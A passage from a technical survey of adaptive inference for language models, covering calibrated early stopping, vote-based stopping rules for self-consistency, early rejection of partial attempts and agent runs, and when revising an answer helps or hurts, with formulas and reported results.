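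The measured errors are much higher than α. Across three open models and four mathematics collections, with α = 0.1, an average of 26% of all runs stopped early on a wrong answer that the full run would have corrected. With α = 0.01, the average was 13%. Lee and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that allows stability to drift upward, but it multiplies α by a constant that they measured at 158 or more for every combination of model and collection. Even with α = 0.01, this puts the limit on the error rate above 100%.

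CES still did well as a practical rule. When the system could use at most half the tokens of a full run, CES reached 57.4% accuracy, compared with 44.1% for the best version of Conformal Thinking calibrated on 50 questions. Full runs averaged 72.6%. When neither method could give up, CES led by less, 56.7% to 54.5%. A smaller α reliably made CES more cautious, but a developer can't predict the error rate from α. For a strict limit on wrong answers, Lee and colleagues recommend adding a calibration step.

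### What breaks a guarantee

Changing the model or the task can invalidate any threshold set on labeled data. When Dong and colleagues moved calibrated rules to another task, 18 of 44 task pairs exceeded the 5% target, and recalibrating on the new task brought all 18 within the target. Wang and colleagues found that a lower threshold set on short chains worked less well on long ones, because its schedule depends on length. Wald's test also depends on the accept rates. If wrong answers to a new kind of question pass a single call 40% of the time instead of 20%, the test above accepts 23% of them instead of 1.5%.

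Small shifts in the distribution of p-values matter more in longer searches. Cho and Sun show that if the distribution moves by at most ε from the one the method assumes, and no multiplier exceeds M, the limit α can grow to α(1 + Mε)^T after T steps. With α = 0.05, M = 5 and ε = 0.01, the limit can grow to 8% after 10 steps and 57% after 50.

Testing many settings on the same calibration questions makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes. The margin in Conformal Thinking is valid for one setting chosen in advance, but the method tries many signals and thresholds on the same questions and keeps the most efficient setting that passes. Wang and colleagues mention the Bonferroni correction but didn't use it in their experiments. With 100 settings and 50 questions, it would raise the margin from 17 to 28 percentage points. A developer who rewrites the prompt after each failed calibration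 and retries on the same questions has the same problem, and it is harder to correct because nobody can list all the prompts that might have been tried.

Dependent verifier calls make Wald's ratio overstate the evidence. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong candidates and always repeats its first verdict on any candidate, right or wrong. The first acceptance still multiplies the evidence by 4, but later ones add nothing. A system that assumes independence will multiply the evidence by 64 after three acceptances and accept 20% of wrong candidates, far above its 5% limit. An e-process handles this correctly only if its multipliers account for the dependence. The evidence would then stay at 4, and the system would never accept. Judges that share mistakes, like those Iyengar tested, fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

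As with prediction sets, averages hide poor results on hard questions even when every assumption holds. If users later send a larger share of hard questions, the average error can exceed its target even if the model's accuracy on each kind of question hasn't changed. In the CES results for Qwen3-8B with α = 0.1, early stopping lost 17% of questions on MATH-500 and 35% on the harder AIME problems.

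## Can agreement among answers replace a verifier as the signal to stop?

A system without a verifier can compare its answers with one another. In self-consistency, it samples several solutions to a question, ignores the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. The idea is that different lines of reasoning can lead to the same right answer, while mistakes tend to produce different wrong ones. The method needs no second model or labeled questions, but a program must be able to match the answers, as it can with numbers or multiple-choice letters. The usual version draws a fixed number of answers, often 40, even if the first ten all agree.

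### Stopping when the vote looks settled

Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, made self-consistency adaptive by checking the vote after every draw. Their main rule uses only the vote counts of the leading answer, v₁, and the runner-up, v₂. It assumes every split between the two is equally likely before sampling, so the leader's long-run share of their combined votes follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution. Sampling stops when the probability that this share is above one half, meaning the leader would still be ahead of the runner-up after unlimited draws, exceeds 0.95.

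This probability equals the chance that v₁ + v₂ + 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most v₁ heads. With votes of 4 to 1, that means at most four heads in six tosses. Seven of the 64 sequences have five or six heads, so the probability is 57/64, or 0.89. With votes of 4 to 3, it means at most four heads in eight tosses, and the probability is 163/256, or 0.64. The system continues in both cases. If only the leader gains more votes, the search at 4 to 1 stops at 6 to 1, and the search at 4 to 3 stops at 9 to 3. A unanimous vote stops at 4 to 0.

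*Escape Sky-high Cost* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler condition. The system draws answers in separate windows of five, or eight for the MATH benchmark, and stops when all the answers in one window agree. If no window is unanimous, it takes a vote over all the answers drawn. An answer that isn't the model's most common one has a probability of at most one half, so it makes up a whole window of eight at most once in 256 times. But even an answer that the model gives 80% of the time makes up a whole window of five only a third of the time, so the system needs about 15 draws on average to stop.

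Both methods saved many draws, though the models tested are now old. With a limit of 40 draws, Aggarwal and colleagues' rule averaged 10.0 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 21.7 for the weaker Vicuna-13B, and accuracy changed by 0.2 points or less. Li and colleagues' rule cut GPT-4's draws on GSM8K from 40 to 8.0 with no loss of accuracy. On the harder MATH questions, it cut draws from 64 to only 42.4 for GPT-4 and 62.5 for Llama-2-7B, because the answers seldom agreed. All such figures depend on an honest count of draws, and a provider that bills for each draw may have reason to inflate the count.

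### Using what earlier questions looked like

The Beta rule treats a vote of 4 to 1 the same way on every question. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, ICML 2026) adds a prior about how concentrated the model's answers are. The prior lists how often the model gives its most common answer, its second most common and so on, without identifying the answers. For example, the frequencies might be 70%, 20% and 10%.

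To find the probability that the current leader is the favorite, the system considers every way of matching the observed answers to the frequencies. With votes of 4 to 1, the leader could be the 70% answer, which has a weight of 0.7⁴ × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.0720. It could be the 20% answer, with a weight of 0.2⁴ × (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.0013, or the 10% answer, with a weight of 0.0001. The first weight is 98% of the total. The same votes mean much less if the model's answers are spread more evenly:

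| Prior | Leader is the favorite at 4 to 1 | Leader is the favorite at 4 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Beta rule) | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The system stops when this probability reaches a target 1 − δ. The number of possible matchings grows factorially with the number of distinct answers, so the exact calculation soon becomes too slow. Huang and colleagues therefore track only three counts: the leader's votes, the runner-up's votes and all other votes combined. They prove that, if the system knows the frequencies, this is as good as the exact calculation when the target is very strict. In both cases, the average number of draws approaches

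log(1/δ) / ((p₁ − p₂) log(p₁/p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest frequencies. The other counts stop mattering because, after many draws, the only plausible mistake left is that the leader and the runner-up are the wrong way round. Each vote for the leader multiplies the odds against that mistake by p₁/p₂, each vote for the runner-up divides them by the same amount, and votes for other answers don't change them. A system that tracks only the leader's count can't calculate these odds, so it needs more draws.

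One simulation had eight possible answers, the two most likely with probabilities of 50% and 20%. With a target of 95%, the three-count rule averaged 12.4 draws, the exact rule 12.1, and the Beta rule 24.6. The Beta rule found the favorite 99.5% of the time, so it used many more draws than the target required. With a target of 70%, it stopped too early, because a single vote already gives a Beta probability of 0.75. It always stopped after one draw and found the favorite only half the time.

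A developer doesn't know the frequencies for a new question. In a more realistic test, Huang and colleagues collected frequency lists from 70% of the questions in a dataset, gave each list equal weight, and tested the rule on the rest. They simulated the draws from 40 stored answers per question. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, with a target of 99%, the results were:

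| Model | Beta rule: draws, accuracy | Three counts with learned prior: draws, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 8.0, 87.6% | 6.2, 88.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6, 86.0% | 5.1, 85.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 12.0, 90.0% | 9.1, 89.3% |

With a target of 95%, the rule stopped after one draw for the first two models and so used 80% fewer draws. But it was no longer using agreement, because the first answer had usually been the favorite on earlier questions. A learned prior also doesn't always help. For GPT-4o mini on DisambiguationQA, a set of questions about ambiguous pronouns, the rule averaged 14.2 draws at the 99% target, compared with 12.6 for the Beta rule.

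### Approaching an unlimited vote

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, ask how accurate a vote would be with unlimited draws, and how cheaply a system can get close. Their rule needs no earlier questions. It uses a Dirichlet process prior, which sets aside a little probability for answers that haven't appeared yet. From this the system estimates the probability P that the leader is the model's most common answer, and calculates a Bayes factor, a measure of the strength of the evidence:

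BF = s × P / (1 − P)

where s is the number of distinct answers so far. The system stops when the factor reaches a chosen threshold or after 100 draws. Votes of 4 to 1 give a factor of about 16 and votes of 4 to 3 about 3.5, so a threshold of 10 would stop the first search and continue the second.

On MATH-500 with GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model from 2025, an average of 3 adaptive draws matched the accuracy of 10 fixed ones, and an average of about 10 matched 100. Token use fell by less, because the rule stops early mostly on easy questions, which have short answers. Close votes take far more draws to settle. Komiyama and colleagues prove that the number of draws grows at most with the inverse square of the gap between the frequencies of the two most common answers, so halving the gap can quadruple the draws. According to *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026), earlier theoretical work found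 that best-of-N with a verifier depends only linearly on the gap.

### When the most common answer is wrong

Each of these rules estimates which answer the model gives most often. A 95% probability that the leading answer so far is the model's most frequent answer is not a 95% probability that it is correct. The same is true of sequential likelihood tests that certify the leading answer. With unlimited draws, the accuracy of voting equals the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is correct. For GPT-OSS-20B, this limit was 90.0% on the 2025 AIME problems, up from 74.4% for a single draw, and 72.2% on GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest GPQA questions, up from 64.2%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls this limit the "modal ceiling". The chance that at least one draw is correct keeps rising after the vote has reached this ceiling.

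Suppose a model answers the kennel question with 56 kilograms half the time and with the correct 147 only 30% of the time. A vote over many draws will almost always pick 56, and the Beta rule will eventually stop on it with high confidence. Yet ten draws have a 97% chance of including at least one 147. Given enough draws, a first-accept rule whose verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones would be right 89% of the time.

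A verifier can also do worse than a vote. With many draws, best-of-N tends to return a rare wrong answer that the reward model overrates, as in the earlier example of a confident layout. Such an answer hardly affects a vote. If the model gives 147 in 60% of draws, a vote over many draws almost always returns 147. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) concludes that more varied samples help best-of-N if they bring in a correct answer, but can hurt voting by spreading the votes.

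Komiyama and colleagues compared several ways of choosing among five answers from GPT-OSS-20B to each 2025 AIME problem. Voting was the most accurate, at 85.4%. The other methods, which included reward models and a language model judge, scored between 75.8% and 82.9%. A perfect verifier would have reached 91.0%, so voting missed some correct answers that a good enough verifier could have found.

Voting does much less for weak models on hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers to each GPQA Diamond question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Compared with a single draw, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained a great deal. Strong agreement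 was a poor sign of correctness. In the group of questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, compared with 25% for random guessing. Agreement did help save compute. When Bahuguna stopped after eight draws if at least 75% of them agreed, and voted over 64 otherwise, Qwen needed 37% fewer draws and was almost as accurate.

Models that reason at length before answering may repeat the same wrong answer more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with their reasoning mode on and off. For the 8B model on MATH-500, two wrong answers to the same question matched 38% of the time with reasoning off and 51% with it on. The figure rose in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark. This makes agreement weaker evidence on the questions a model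 gets wrong. But reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were correct, from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so the overall benefit of voting changed little.

### Combining votes with scores

A system can also weight each vote by a score. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) attaches a confidence C between 0 and 1 to each draw, taken from the generator's token probabilities or from a reward model. For each possible answer, the system multiplies C for every draw that gave that answer by (1 − C)/(K − 1) for every draw that didn't, where K is the number of possible answers, including one slot for answers not yet seen. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products and stops when the largest resulting share reaches a threshold.

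Suppose two draws give 56 with confidence 0.4 and one gives 147 with confidence 0.9. With K = 3, the product for 56 is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.008, and for 147 it is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081. The share of 147 is 87%, even though more draws gave 56. If the first draw's confidence is above the threshold, the search ends there, as under a first-accept rule, so it can stop too early when the reward model gives high confidence to a wrong answer.

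Aghazadeh and colleagues tested this on five benchmarks with two 7-billion-parameter models and a limit of 16 draws:

| Rule | Average draws | Average accuracy | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 16 | 16.0 | 73.0% | 81.2% | 77.3% | 50.0% |
| Unanimous window of 4 | 9.1 | 72.5% | 81.1% | 77.3% | 48.0% |
| Beta rule | 8.6 | 72.6% | 81.2% | 77.3% | 48.1% |
| CGES, token probabilities | 6.7 | 72.5% | 81.0% | 77.7% | 47.9% |
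| CGES, reward model | 8.9 | 69.3% | 81.6% | 66.7% | 45.2% |

Token probabilities saved about two more draws than the Beta rule at the same accuracy. The reward model did very well on the kind of mathematics it was trained for, needing only 2.9 draws on MATH-500, but it lost 10.6 points of accuracy on the 30 AIME problems. On GPQA, no source of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, and every version of CGES was less accurate than the full vote. The savings are also somewhat overstated, because a developer without labeled questions couldn't choose the threshold the way the researchers did. For each benchmark, they reported the lowest threshold that kept accuracy within 0.2 points of the full vote, or the highest one tested if none did.

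Confidence scores seem more useful for stopping sooner than for choosing a better answer. Althoubi compared plain voting with seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, using eight models, five benchmarks and eight answers per question. None of the 280 combinations was significantly more accurate than plain voting. Weighted and plain votes gave the same result 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56% of the time.

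A confidence score can even reverse in meaning. When Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals for Qwen3-8B, a high probability on the answer itself counted as evidence that the answer was correct when reasoning was off, but as evidence against it when reasoning was on.

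## When can a partial solution be abandoned?

Most of the rules so far evaluate only finished answers. Early rejection drops an attempt partway through if its score is low, on the assumption that an unfinished attempt's score predicts how good the finished one would be.

### Tokens saved and winners lost

Suppose a system starts N attempts that would each run to L tokens. After ℓ tokens it scores them all and drops a fraction d. The number of tokens it avoids generating is

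dN(L − ℓ)

In return, it accepts a probability q of dropping the attempt that would have won. If losing the winner lowers the quality of the returned answer by G on average, and a token costs c in the same units, the bet pays off when

c × dN(L − ℓ) > qG

If a system starts 16 attempts of 1,000 tokens each and drops half of them a quarter of the way through, it generates 16 × 250 = 4,000 tokens before the drop and 8 × 750 = 6,000 after it. The total is 10,000 tokens instead of 16,000, or 37.5% fewer, but scoring the 16 partial attempts uses some additional compute.

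The same 10,000 tokens would also cover ten complete attempts with no early check. Ten attempts picked at random from the 16 include the best one 62.5% of the time, so, as a rough guide, early rejection is worthwhile here only if the eight attempts it keeps include the best one more often than that. Dropping eight at random keeps the best attempt only 50% of the time. If partial and final scores are normal with a correlation of 0.5, dropping the eight with the lowest partial scores keeps it about 83% of the time. A system can also use the saved tokens to start more attempts, since 25 attempts with 12 dropped at the quarter mark use exactly 16,000 tokens.

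### Speculative rejection

The best-known version starts large. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, noticed that best-of-N leaves much of a GPU's memory empty at first, because short prefixes take up little room. Their algorithm fills that space:

1. Start so many attempts that the GPU would run out of memory long before they finished.
2. Generate until memory is nearly full.
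3. Score every prefix with a reward model.
4. Drop the lowest-scoring fraction, for example half, and keep generating the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 whenever memory fills up again.
6. Return the finished answer with the highest score.

To show why this might work, they generated 1,000 answers to one prompt with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored each after 256 tokens and again at the end. The answer with the highest final score had a partial score of 2.92. Dropping every answer that scored below 2.92 at 256 tokens would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and still returned the same winner. A running system couldn't set this cutoff because it doesn't know the winner's partial score in advance. They also calculated the correlation between partial and final scores on 100 AlpacaFarm prompts. They call it "substantial" but report its spread across prompts instead of an average, and they expect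 it to vary too much for a single drop rate to suit every prompt.

With Llama-3-8B, speculative rejection on one GPU reached reward scores that best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach. The gain was smaller for the instruction-tuned version, whose shorter answers left time for fewer rounds of rejection. When GPT-4-Turbo compared answers from each method with those from best-of-120, speculative rejection won 66% of comparisons and best-of-3,840 won 63%, averaged over three generators. For Mistral-7B, however, speculative rejection won 69% and best-of-3,840 won 76%.

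Some of the hardware advantage comes from engineering. Sun and colleagues wrote their own efficient inference system but ran best-of-N on a standard library function, and they attribute part of one speedup to that library's inefficiency. The experiments also measured reward and preference, not correctness. A reward model that overrates an answer's opening may well overrate the whole answer, which would raise the correlation between its scores for the opening and the whole answer without making early rejection safer.

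### Scoring in the middle of a step

*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea within single steps of reasoning. It modifies beam search, which generates several versions of the next step, scores each with a process reward model, keeps the best few and branches again from those. The modified version scores each candidate step after its first 32, 64 or 128 tokens and completes only the top quarter.

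They assume that the score F of a complete step depends on its partial score P through

F = g(P) + noise

where g is an increasing function and the noise averages zero. They also assume that the attempts' expected partial scores are in the same order as their expected final scores. With N attempts, noise of size σ, and a gap Δ between the expected partial score of the best attempt and that of its closest rival, their limit on the probability of dropping the best attempt is

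(N − 1) × exp(−Δ²/4σ²)

This limit is useful only when the gap is large. With 16 attempts and a gap of 2σ, the limit is 5.5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. A limit of 5% requires a gap of 4.8σ. When several attempts branch from the same point, they have the same expected score until the generator writes something different in each, so the gap Δ is zero. The ordering assumption also excludes attempts that start badly and recover, which are the ones early rejection is most likely to lose.

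The measurements support the first assumption better. Halfway through a step, the partial score explained 63% of the variance in the full score with one reward model and 72% with another (correlations of 0.79 and 0.85). The correlation was 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64. Cheshmi and colleagues also treat each token's contribution as independent to derive a rule of thumb that the correlation is √(ℓ/L), where ℓ is the partial length and L is the full length. Under this rule, a correlation of 0.8 requires 64% of the full length, and the correlations measured at 32 and 64 tokens would imply steps of only about 50 to 80 tokens. A check at 32 tokens may therefore come more than halfway through a typical step.

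Even a correlation of 0.78 leaves a lot of room for error. If scores are normal, keeping the top 4 of 16 drops the best attempt roughly one time in six, though at a correlation of 0.9 only about one time in twenty. The results on MATH-500 with 16 attempts show a similar pattern. Each cell gives accuracy, with the compute saved in brackets:

| Generator | No early rejection | Check after 32 tokens | After 64 tokens | After 128 tokens |
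|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.1% | 44.6% (17%) | 48.7% (29%) | 48.7% (43%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.1% | 51.4% (14%) | 55.6% (35%) | 60.4% (50%) |

According to the paper's summary, early rejection cuts computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 with no loss of accuracy. But for Llama on MATH-500, checking after 32 tokens lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points at every number of attempts tried. Two other results in the table are hard to explain. Later checks saved more compute than earlier ones, even though each dropped attempt had run for longer. Qwen was also more accurate with early rejection than without it, even though both methods keep the same number of attempts at each step. Cheshmi and colleagues suggest that better surviving attempts lead to fewer long, failing continuations. That may be right, but I would want to see both effects replicated on larger models before relying on either.

 

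### Random dropping as a baseline

Two scores from the same verifier can be highly correlated even if the surviving attempts are not correct more often. In *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*, Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether the survivors are correct more often. Their system starts 64 attempts, scores them at 2,048 tokens and finishes only eight. Dropping attempts at random would leave average accuracy unchanged, so a score is useful only if the eight survivors are right more often than the original 64.

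When an ordinary process reward model chose which partial solutions to drop, the survivors' accuracy was on average only 0.2 points higher than with no dropping, across four open models of 1.5 to 20 billion parameters and four mathematics competitions. In half of the 16 combinations of model and competition, it was lower. Bi and colleagues' own method, STOP, raised accuracy by 3.8 points on average and cut token use by 68 to 81%. On GPQA's science questions, it raised accuracy by 6 to 15 points.

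STOP differs from the reward model in its training data and its input. To build the data, the researchers had the generator finish each prefix 32 times and recorded how often it reached the right answer. They then trained a small add-on to the generator to predict this success rate from the generator's internal state. Retraining the external reward model on the same data raised its average gain to 1.2 points, so the data seem to account for part of STOP's advantage, and access to the internal state seems to account for much of the rest.

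How many attempts to keep depends on how much of the solution the system has seen. Bi and colleagues fitted a formula to their results that gives the share to keep. For answers of about 8,650 tokens, a check at 2,048 tokens and a budget of 158,000 tokens, that share is about 10%. For answers of 12,000 tokens, a check at 3,000 and a budget of 275,000, it is about 30%.

### Agents that change direction

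An agent that searches the web or edits software can take dozens of steps, so abandoning a failing run early could save a great deal. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, an August 2026 paper, found that the usual signs of uncertainty give little warning. They ran five open models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on three sets of difficult research questions. At each step the agent stated its confidence, and the researchers also calculated four measures from its token probabilities. Halfway through a run, no signal had an average AUC above 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. At 90% of the run, all were still below 0.70. Stated confidence, the best of them, then rose to 0.85 at the end:

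| Tasks | 20% of the run | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, five models | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Command-line tasks, three models | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Abandoning research runs whose stated confidence was below 80% at the halfway point would have stopped 62% of the runs that failed. The precision Li and colleagues report implies that this rule would also have stopped roughly half of the runs that went on to succeed.

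Their explanation is that agents often drop one line of search and try another, so early confidence refers to a path the agent later leaves. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, agents switched at least once in 87% of runs. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then rose to 95% when it combined the clues and found the right man. A rule that stopped runs when confidence fell below 60% would have ended this one a step before the agent found him. Command-line agents switched less often, perhaps because their actions change files and are harder to undo. This lower rate of switching may be why their early confidence was more informative.

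Other signals may do better. In one agent's BrowseComp runs, a second model that checked for repeated failed searches had an AUC of 0.68 at the halfway point, compared with 0.56 for the agent's stated confidence. But as with Iyengar's scores for software patches, part of such figures may come from recognizing hard tasks rather than failing runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines how much of a monitor's accuracy remains when the monitor compares runs of the same task.

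Some failures can't be predicted early because the run could still succeed at that point. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) took 60 failed runs of a coding agent and estimated the remaining chance of success at intermediate points by continuing the runs from there. The decisive mistake came at a median of 27% of the way through. Nine runs were lost within the first five steps, but nine others could still have succeeded until the last step.

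### Small errors at every check

Checking more often gives a system more chances to catch a bad attempt, and more chances to drop a good one. If each check has a 2% chance of dropping a good attempt and the errors are independent, the attempt survives 20 checks with probability

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

If a partial solution must pass 20 independent checks, and each check wrongly rejects 2% of good attempts, about a third of good attempts are lost. To keep 95% of them, each check could wrongly reject only about 0.26%.

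Real errors are probably not independent. If the verifier would wrongly reject the same 2% of good attempts at every check, 98% survive all 20. Having several good attempts also helps, since even if errors are independent, the chance of losing all of three good attempts is under 4%. The risk is greatest on hard questions, where perhaps only one attempt in the batch would have succeeded.

A developer can limit errors over the whole run instead of guessing how they combine. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) does this for coding agents. It caps the share of successful runs that the monitor may abort, then catches as many failing runs as it can within that limit. With the cap at 5%, the method cut token use by 15 to 20%, far less than the savings reported for mathematics.

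Errors also accumulate when a verifier steers each choice instead of dropping attempts. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, where any string without a *c* is acceptable. The verifier is nearly perfect but gives slightly too high a score to prefixes ending in *a*. If those scores are 10% too high, the system picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The bias is hard to notice in one letter, but an output of 10,000 letters almost never has the right balance. In a second example, the verifier's scores arrive one step late, so they can't help choose the next letter, but they do show whether the previous choice was a mistake. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let the system erase recent steps and try again, and prove that this prevents errors from growing with length for a broad class of verifier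 errors.

### Attempts that start badly and recover

Dropping an attempt is completely safe only if no continuation could be correct. A solution to the kennel problem that begins by counting one dog of each breed is wrong so far, but the generator may still correct the mistake. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calls a check sound if it rejects only attempts that have no correct continuation, and notes that learned reward models generally aren't sound.

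Crude cutoffs discard many attempts that would have recovered. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) compared two rules at 2,000 words on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. A fixed length cutoff left accuracy at 10.0% and 6.7%, respectively. A rule based on repeated bursts of backtracking stopped about a quarter of the attempts and kept accuracy at 73.5% and 64.5%. It did not stop an attempt for a single early correction, because such attempts often recover. A developer can measure recovery by cutting wrong solutions at different points and having the generator finish each one many times. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) does this at every tenth of a solution's length.

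Another option is to make rejection reversible. *Beyond the Frontier* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) stores the text of dropped prefixes so that the search can return to them. It chooses the highest-scoring prefixes from a random part of this pool. This sometimes leaves out overrated prefixes, which would otherwise keep beating the same older ones. On mathematics benchmarks, this gave higher accuracy for the same number of tokens than searches that discard prefixes permanently.

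### Comparing attempts or using a cutoff

Speculative rejection and STOP compare attempts with one another, which suits reward models whose scores aren't comparable across prompts and always leaves at least one attempt. But they drop the same fraction whatever the scores are, so if all 16 attempts are hopeless, they still finish eight. An absolute cutoff could drop all 16, but it could also drop 16 good attempts on a prompt where scores run low. Comparison also requires the attempts to be at the same stage, which is impractical for an agent whose runs take hours or change real files.

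For attempts made one at a time, the right cutoff depends on how much work remains. Suppose a fresh attempt succeeds with probability p, a perfect verifier checks finished answers, and the system keeps trying until one passes. A fresh success then takes L/p tokens on average. Finishing the current attempt takes L − ℓ tokens and succeeds with probability v, so it is worth finishing when

v > p(1 − ℓ/L)

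If a fresh attempt has a probability p = 0.2 of success, an attempt at a quarter of its length is worth finishing when its own chance of success, v, is above 15%, and one at three quarters when v is above 5%. An attempt can therefore be less likely to succeed than a fresh start and still be worth finishing, because finishing it takes less computation. The rule requires an accurate estimate of v for the particular question, and a process reward model's score is often a poor one.

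## When should a system stop revising its answer?

A system can ask the model to revise an attempt instead of drawing another. A revision replaces the earlier answer and may be worse, whereas after a fresh draw the system can still return the earlier answer. In the kennel example, a model that rechecks a correct 147 kilograms might change it to 49. The decision to stop therefore depends on how often revision makes an answer worse as well as how often it helps.

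### The break-even belief

Let b be the system's current belief that its answer is right, as a probability. Let α be the chance that a revision repairs a wrong answer, and β the chance that it breaks a right one. After one revision, the answer is right with probability

b(1 − β) + (1 − b)α

Subtracting b leaves the expected gain from revising:

(1 − b)α − bβ

The gain is zero when b equals

b* = α / (α + β)

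The system should revise if b is below b* and stop if it is above. Suppose α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, so that b* is 0.75. At b = 0.6, a revision repairs the answer with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and breaks it with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, for an expected gain of 6 percentage points. At b = 0.9, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.09, so revising loses 6 points on average. If a revision is worth its compute only when the expected gain exceeds c, the threshold falls to (α − c)/(α + β), which is 0.70 for c = 0.02.

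Replacing the answer with an independent draw is a special case of revision. A fresh draw is right with probability p whatever the old answer was, so α = p, β = 1 − p and b* = p. With p = 0.3, a fresh draw repairs wrong answers as often as the revision above but turns 70% of right answers wrong, compared with 10% for that revision.

The rule compares stopping now with revising exactly once more. It can stop slightly too early because it doesn't account for the option of checking the revised answer and revising again.

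If a system revises every answer, its accuracy approaches b* regardless of its starting accuracy. For example, when α and β give a b* of 75%, an accuracy of 60% rises to 66% and then 70%, while an accuracy of 90% falls to 84% and then 80%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this result in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight models, including Llama-3-8B and GPT-4 Turbo. They measured α and β in a single round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results. To do better than b*, a system has to choose which answers to revise.

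### How often revision helps and harms

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 open models to revise their answers once without new information. Accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and for 10 of 28 on GSM8K.

Two results show why starting accuracy matters. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ both corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The 8B model also made 19% of its right answers wrong, which puts b* at 65%. It started below that, at 17%, so its accuracy rose to 43%. The 70B model made 5% of its right answers wrong, which puts b* at 87%. It started above that, at 89%, so its accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

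On BoolQ, prompts that pushed models harder to change their answers increased harmful changes more than corrections. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) found that feedback on an outdated version can also do harm in code repair. Qwen2.5-14B broke 4 of 135 correct programs when it received test results for the current program, and 34 when the results came from an earlier, faulty version. In a separate test that forced the 7B version to keep revising, 82.0% of programs were correct after one revision and 67.3% after two, although 84.7% of the runs had produced a correct program by then.

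Limiting what a revision may change can reduce the damage. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the break-even rule to financial questions, with b as the share of required facts that an answer gets right. An ordinary check-and-revise pass recovered 8.1% of the missing or wrong facts and damaged 6.7% of the correct ones. At those rates, revision recovers more facts than it damages only if fewer than 55% were right in the draft. The paper's method first estimates how much of the draft is wrong and leaves it alone if revision is unlikely to help. Otherwise, it points the model to a specific passage or calculation and allows only a local correction or an addition. Across all drafts, including those left alone, the method recovered 14.6% of the missing or wrong facts and damaged 2.1% of the correct ones.

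### Estimating the belief from verifier votes

A running system has to estimate b. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents VRR-Stop, which does this by calling a noisy verifier eight times on the current answer. Its starting estimate is the share of first answers that are right. Like Wald's test, it treats the calls as independent and multiplies the odds that the answer is right by t/f for each acceptance and by (1 − t)/(1 − f) for each rejection, where t and f are the verifier's true and false accept rates.

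Suppose the verifier accepts right answers with probability t = 0.8 and wrong ones with probability f = 0.4, and 70% of first answers are right. Each acceptance then doubles the odds that the answer is right, and each rejection divides them by three. Six acceptances and two rejections raise the system's belief that the answer is right to 94%, while five and three leave it at 73%. With a stopping threshold b* of 75%, the system stops in the first case and revises in the second. If revision keeps a right answer right 90% of the time and corrects a wrong one 30% of the time, belief in the revised answer starts at 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.3, or 74%, and the next eight votes update it.

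The method needs estimates of four rates:

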